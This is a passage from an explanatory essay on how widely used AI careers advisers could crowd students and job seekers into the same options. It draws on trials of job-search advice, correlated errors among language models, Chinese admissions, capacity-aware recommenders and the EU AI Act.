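and the typical miss of the average is the square root of that. The table applies the formula to 100 advisers who each miss by 20 percent, in an occupation that will need 40,000 newcomers:

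| Correlation between errors | Typical miss of the average | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 800 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 3,600 |
| 0.8 | 18% | 7,200 |

If advisers' errors are independent, some students hear that an occupation is better than it is and others that it is worse, so the mistakes mostly cancel. Nearly everyone hears the same mistake when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and even a million advisers would together miss by 18 percent. Human advice has probably never been independent either, since many counsellors read the same official projections.

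The value of 0.8 comes from tests of language models on other subjects. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and it was still 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors was 0.1 to 0.3.

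That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figure comes from different questions. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens, which raises the correlation between any group of forecasters' errors. The models are also old, but newer ones may be no more diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance.

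Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint forecasts were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent for one agent alone.

A student who asks three chatbots therefore gains little accuracy over asking one. If each is typically off by 20 percent and their errors correlate at 0.77, the average of the three is typically off by 18 percent. With three independent sources, it would be off by 12 percent.

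The models' shared mistakes matter only if people adopt them, and Spiro found no clear sign that Metaculus forecasters had done so. Their predictions moved toward the models' after ChatGPT appeared, but new evidence would explain a shift of about that size. The test was weak, with about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the models, so they have less reason to copy the models than a 17-year-old choosing a course does.

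### What happened when more job seekers got advice

Even a correct forecast can lose its value if an adviser sends many people to the same good option at once, a problem called congestion. The best evidence comes from job search, where outcomes appear within months.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with all 92,098 people receiving Danish unemployment insurance on 17 March 2019. Recipients had to visit the public job site at least once a week, and the researchers put their advice on its main page. One message showed the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations a person had listed. Another suggested up to three further occupations, chosen from the five that earlier job seekers with the same listed occupation had most often moved into. Some people saw both messages, and a control group saw neither.

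The study also varied the proportion of people who got advice in each area, from none in ten municipalities to about 60 percent in 44 and about 90 percent in the other 44. Where fewer than half of local job seekers got advice, either message alone raised hours worked over the next year by about 9.5 percent and earnings by about 8.5 percent. Where more than three quarters got advice, people who received either message alone did no better than the control group.

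People who got no advice were no worse off, and may have gained a little because some of their competitors applied elsewhere. The advice harmed people whose rivals got the same advice. In areas where few people got advice, recipients applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than the control group did. This advantage shrank as more people received advice, and disappeared in the areas where the most people did.

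Altmann and colleagues' estimates for the suggested occupations allow a rough calculation of what advising more people is worth. The figures are gains in yearly earnings, in Danish kroner, compared with an area where nobody gets advice. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

| Share who get advice | Gain for those who get it | Gain for those who do not | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
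| 50% | 9,300 | 4,000 | 6,600 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 7,100 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 100 | | 100 |

The total gain is largest when about half of job seekers get advice, and it is nearly zero when everyone does. The calculation assumes that the effects change linearly. The gain for people without advice is uncertain, but the peak is still at about half if that gain is left out.

The size of these gains is somewhat doubtful, though their decline as advice spread is more convincing. The suggestions raised the share of applications going to the suggested occupations only from 26.5 to 27.1 percent, a small change to have raised earnings by more than 8 percent. The average participant also lived where 66 percent of job seekers got advice, so the results for areas with little advice come from a minority of the sample.

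In other trials, people who got no help did worse as a result. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied intensive job counselling for young graduates in 235 local labour markets in France, where the share offered counselling varied from none to all. After eight months, graduates offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than others in the same areas. But graduates without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no counselling. On those figures, most of the apparent benefit came from other job seekers' losses, though the second estimate was only marginally significant. The losses were worst where jobs were scarce, and the researchers judged the number of additional jobs negligible compared with the programme's cost.

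A Danish job search assistance programme had a similar effect. Gautier, Muller and colleagues found in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* that unemployed workers left out of the programme took longer to find work once it began in their region. In their model, a national roll-out lowered welfare, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would have recommended it.

In *How can AI improve search and matching*, however, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) found only limited congestion when they tested 59 million personalised recommendations on Sweden's largest online job board. Job seekers who saw the recommendations were 0.6 percent more likely to be in work in the following six months. One reason for the limited congestion may be that the Swedish system drew on each person's clicks and recommended individual vacancies, while the Danish system gave the same short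 list to everyone with the same listed occupation. Another may be that an effect of 0.6 percent leaves little room for crowding.

Job seekers can also recover from crowding more easily than students. In the Danish trial, the differences in competition were smaller over twelve months than over the first four weeks, perhaps because people noticed the crowding and applied elsewhere. A student who finds the field crowded at graduation has already spent three or four years on the course.

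### Similar applications in China

CNA reported in June 2026 that Chinese education experts fear a surge in similar applications. Such a surge is easy to illustrate because the admissions computer fills places strictly in order of rank.

Suppose a programme has 50 places and attracts candidates ranked from 18,001 downwards. If 2 percent of them prefer it to anything else they can get, the places run out at about rank 20,500. If recommendations from AI tools raise that share to 5 percent, the places run out at about rank 19,000. A candidate ranked 20,000th would have got in before but now does not, even though the tool's prediction was correct for the years it learned from.

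The next year the tool uses a cut-off of 19,000 and discourages candidates near 20,000, so the cut-off falls again. This is a cobweb cycle with a period of one year instead of four. A well-designed tool would detect the cycle only if it estimated how many candidates were following its advice and its competitors' advice.

Because each programme has a fixed number of places, such crowding mostly changes who gets in. The number of engineers or nurses stays much the same unless universities respond by expanding popular subjects. Candidates whose lists overlap too much with everyone else's may drop to a much worse choice, while other programmes take weaker candidates than usual. No published study appears to have measured how much more alike Chinese candidates' lists have grown since AI tools became common.

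### Recommending with capacity in mind

An adviser can avoid congestion by keeping track of how many people each option can absorb. Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021), in *Designing labor market recommender systems*, tested this on past data from the French public employment service, covering 60,299 job seekers and 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics in one region. When their algorithm picked the single vacancy where each person had the best chance of success, it recommended fewer than 10 percent of the vacancies, and the median job seeker faced 229 rivals.

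The researchers then used optimal transport, a mathematical method originally developed for moving goods between many places as cheaply as possible. They used it to maximise the total of everybody's chances while giving each vacancy an equal share of the recommendations. The method assigns a weight to each pairing of a person and a vacancy. For each person, the algorithm can recommend the vacancy with the largest weight or draw one at random in proportion to the weights.

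| Method | Median rivals | Median chance ignoring rivals | Median chance allowing for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vacancy for each person | 229 | 5.6% | 0.01% |
| Largest weight | 29 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Random draw | 3 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The usual way of testing a recommender ignores competition from other job seekers, so it would rank the methods in the wrong order. The random draw spread people most evenly across vacancies but often sent them to ones that suited them poorly. It did better than the largest-weight method only for people with the lowest chances of success. At the tenth percentile, the chance was 0.5 percent with the random draw and 0.2 percent with the largest-weight method.

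These results assume that everyone applies for the job recommended to them, but in practice not everyone does. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) combined optimal transport with an ordinary recommender. On two other job-market datasets, it also reduced congestion while keeping good matches between people and jobs.

The method requires knowing the capacity of each option. An employment service knows today's vacancies, and a Chinese application tool can look up this year's university places, but nobody knows how many physiotherapists employers will want in 2036. An adviser that spread students across future jobs would be doing manpower planning and would make the usual errors of demand forecasts. Dutch planners limit such errors by revising the intake every few years, and an AI adviser would have to do the same.

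### Advising fewer people, or different people

The Danish results suggest another remedy, which is to advise only the people who gain most. Suggesting occupations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose own occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for those whose occupations had many. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller also found that suggesting occupations to long-term unemployed people in Britain improved their earnings and their chances of finding a stable job, with larger gains for those out of work longest.

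A public employment service can restrict advice in this way. A company with a public chatbot cannot easily refuse half its users, but it can vary its answers. Telling the model that other people are asking the same question may not be enough to make its answers vary. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models playing coordination games kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded different ones, while human players spread out across the options.

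The same study simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. The models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, and whether they stayed concentrated depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. In careers, pay should act like those prices and spread people across occupations, but it responds only after the people who crowded into the same training have graduated. An adviser therefore has to anticipate crowding instead of waiting for pay to correct it.

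### Learning how people respond

An adviser can learn how strongly people respond to its advice by deliberately giving different people different advice and comparing what they do. In the two French field experiments in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, researchers randomly assigned job seekers to different recommendation methods and used the differences in applications to estimate what influences the decision to apply. Both the appeal of a job and the chance of getting it mattered. The second experiment therefore included methods that combined the two, which led to more clicks and applications than the original methods.

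Researchers need to vary the share of people who get advice from one area to another, as Altmann and colleagues did, to learn what would happen if everyone got it. Otherwise, if an adviser measured responses when a quarter of students followed it, its estimates would be wrong once most of them did, as in the first table.

In the surplus example, the company could show a random half of students a surplus of 4,000 and the other half a surplus of 6,000. At a response strength of 1.6, about 1,600 fewer people from the second half would enter the occupation. The difference would be visible in enrolment figures within a year, long before the students looked for work. The method is ethically problematic because at most one of the two numbers can be the company's honest estimate.

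It could avoid lying by randomising which true information people see first, or whether they see the forecast at all, as the Dutch careers experiment did with schools. Students might accept many small differences of this kind if they knew about them. But if a company kept the results to itself, it would learn how to steer students, and nobody else could check where it was steering them.

### Ranges and broader skills

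Publishing a range is a popular way to handle uncertainty, but there is little evidence that it helps. BLS stopped producing its alternative projections, which few people used. Little is known about whether students react less strongly to a range than to a single figure.

A range based on the disagreement between AI models would be misleadingly narrow. If 100 models each miss by 20 percent and their errors correlate at 0.8, their forecasts will typically fall within about 9 percent of their average, but that average will typically miss by 18 percent. A student who saw such close agreement would conclude that the question was nearly settled. The range has to come from past errors, but AI models do not yet have a ten-year forecasting record.

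Training for a group of related occupations protects students better. In the earlier example of ten occupations, independent errors of 20 percent shrank to about 6 percent for the group. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because AI affects all ten occupations at once, the variance formula gives a group error of about 15 percent. Broad training therefore helps least when a technology changes the whole field.

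Some evidence from job search also favours breadth. Le Barbanchon and colleagues' results suggest job recommendations had larger effects when they took people beyond their usual occupations. But a broad course has drawbacks. A hospital cannot employ a graduate in general health studies as a nurse, and employers may prefer applicants who trained for the exact job. The advice is strongest where qualifications are flexible, as in engineering, where most American engineering graduates work in other occupations.

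### The case for steering

All these limits apply to advice that many people follow, and people follow it because the alternatives are often poor, as they are for Chinese families who cannot afford a consultant. In 2024, Macau Daily Times reported on ChatEDU, a free AI service for applicants. Its defenders argued that it would close an information gap for disadvantaged families. China Daily described a father in Wuxi who rejected private agencies because of their prices and uneven quality, and planned to use the education ministry's free service with his daughter.

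Trials partly support the claim that advice helps people with fewer advantages. The Swedish recommendations had larger effects on less educated and unemployed workers, and the British trial helped people who had been out of work for a long time. But not all advice works. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues tested a French website that gave job seekers tips and suggested occupations. Their trial of 212,277 people found only modest effects on how people searched. *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* found that a larger French system, which directed job seekers to firms likely to hire, raised job finding among women by 2 percent.

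AI advisers could also correct themselves faster than a statistical agency that publishes once a year. Suppose that in the surplus example 80 percent of students follow an adviser with a reaction of 2, and that students decide in ten equal groups, one after another. If the adviser tells all of them at the start that the surplus is 8,000, the occupation ends up 4,800 workers short. If it instead tells each group how much of the surplus remains after the previous groups' choices, the final surplus is about 1,400. The adviser can do this without knowing how strongly students react.

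This works only if the adviser can see what students choose, including students who use a rival service. It also corrects only for students' reactions, so if demand for the occupation differs from the forecast, ten small steps produce the same wrong result as one large one.

### The case against steering

An AI adviser with a million users can be right on average, but the students it advises badly have only one career each and don't share in the others' gains. The harm is greater when it gives many students the same bad advice, because they discover the mistake in the same year and compete for the same few alternatives. Students whose parents can support another year of study can recover from a wrong choice more easily than students with loans.

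Spreading people out to prevent congestion also raises a problem of fairness, because the system must recommend second-best options to some people for the benefit of others. In the French data, the random method cut the median chance of success from 5.6 to 1.1 percent, before accounting for competition. A student might accept this if everybody else did too, but would have good reason to resent learning afterwards that the adviser had not been acting only for them.

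Steering can also narrow people's choices without forbidding anything. Alfonso Naya and colleagues compared job recommendations based on job seekers' stated wishes with ones based on their chance of being hired. The median job seeker would have needed 54 applications to reach a 50% chance of being hired with the first method and 12 with the second. But the second method achieved this by ignoring much of what people had asked for, often recommending jobs that paid less than they wanted, had shorter contracts and made little use of their skills. Multiplying the two scores, so that a job had to be both likely and wanted, kept most of the improvement and lost far fewer of the preferences.

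A tool would give the same student different lists of options depending on whether it maximises the chance of admission, later pay or time spent in the app. The choice of goal therefore affects millions of careers, and users cannot see which goal was chosen.

Accountability is weakest when the results of advice take years to appear. A student who takes bad advice in 2026 may not find out until 2030, when the company has replaced the model several times and may have kept no record of the conversation. Human advisers are not always better. Sixth Tone's *Gaokao Results Trigger Wave of College Admissions Scams* describes an investigation by China's state broadcaster into consultants who used false credentials and sold advice written by AI. The families could at least complain about a person, but they might still not have recovered their money or been able to redo their applications.

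### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to the risk of their intended use. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes employment and education. Companies that supply such systems must manage their risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

Those duties do not apply yet. EU Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to National Law Review, the amendment postponed the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most students who choose a course after the new date will start in autumn 2028 or later.

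Whether the Act covers an AI careers adviser depends on who uses it and for what. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that decide admissions, assign people to educational institutions or assess what level of education a person can enter. The list also includes systems for recruiting and selecting workers, including those that place targeted job advertisements. A system that a university uses to rank applicants is clearly on the list. A chatbot that a student asks which degree to take is probably not high-risk, because the student makes the decision and the company did not build the chatbot for admissions.

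A careers tool inside a school, or a job recommender run for employers, is somewhere in between. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to *EU AI Act Timeline Shifts*, an article on the site of FoxxeLabs, a technology company.

Even for a tool on the list, the Act mainly requires the system to treat each person properly. Congestion can still occur when every answer is accurate, unbiased and carefully logged. To detect it, a regulator would need to know how many people received the same recommendation and what they did next, and only the companies that run the advisers hold that information.
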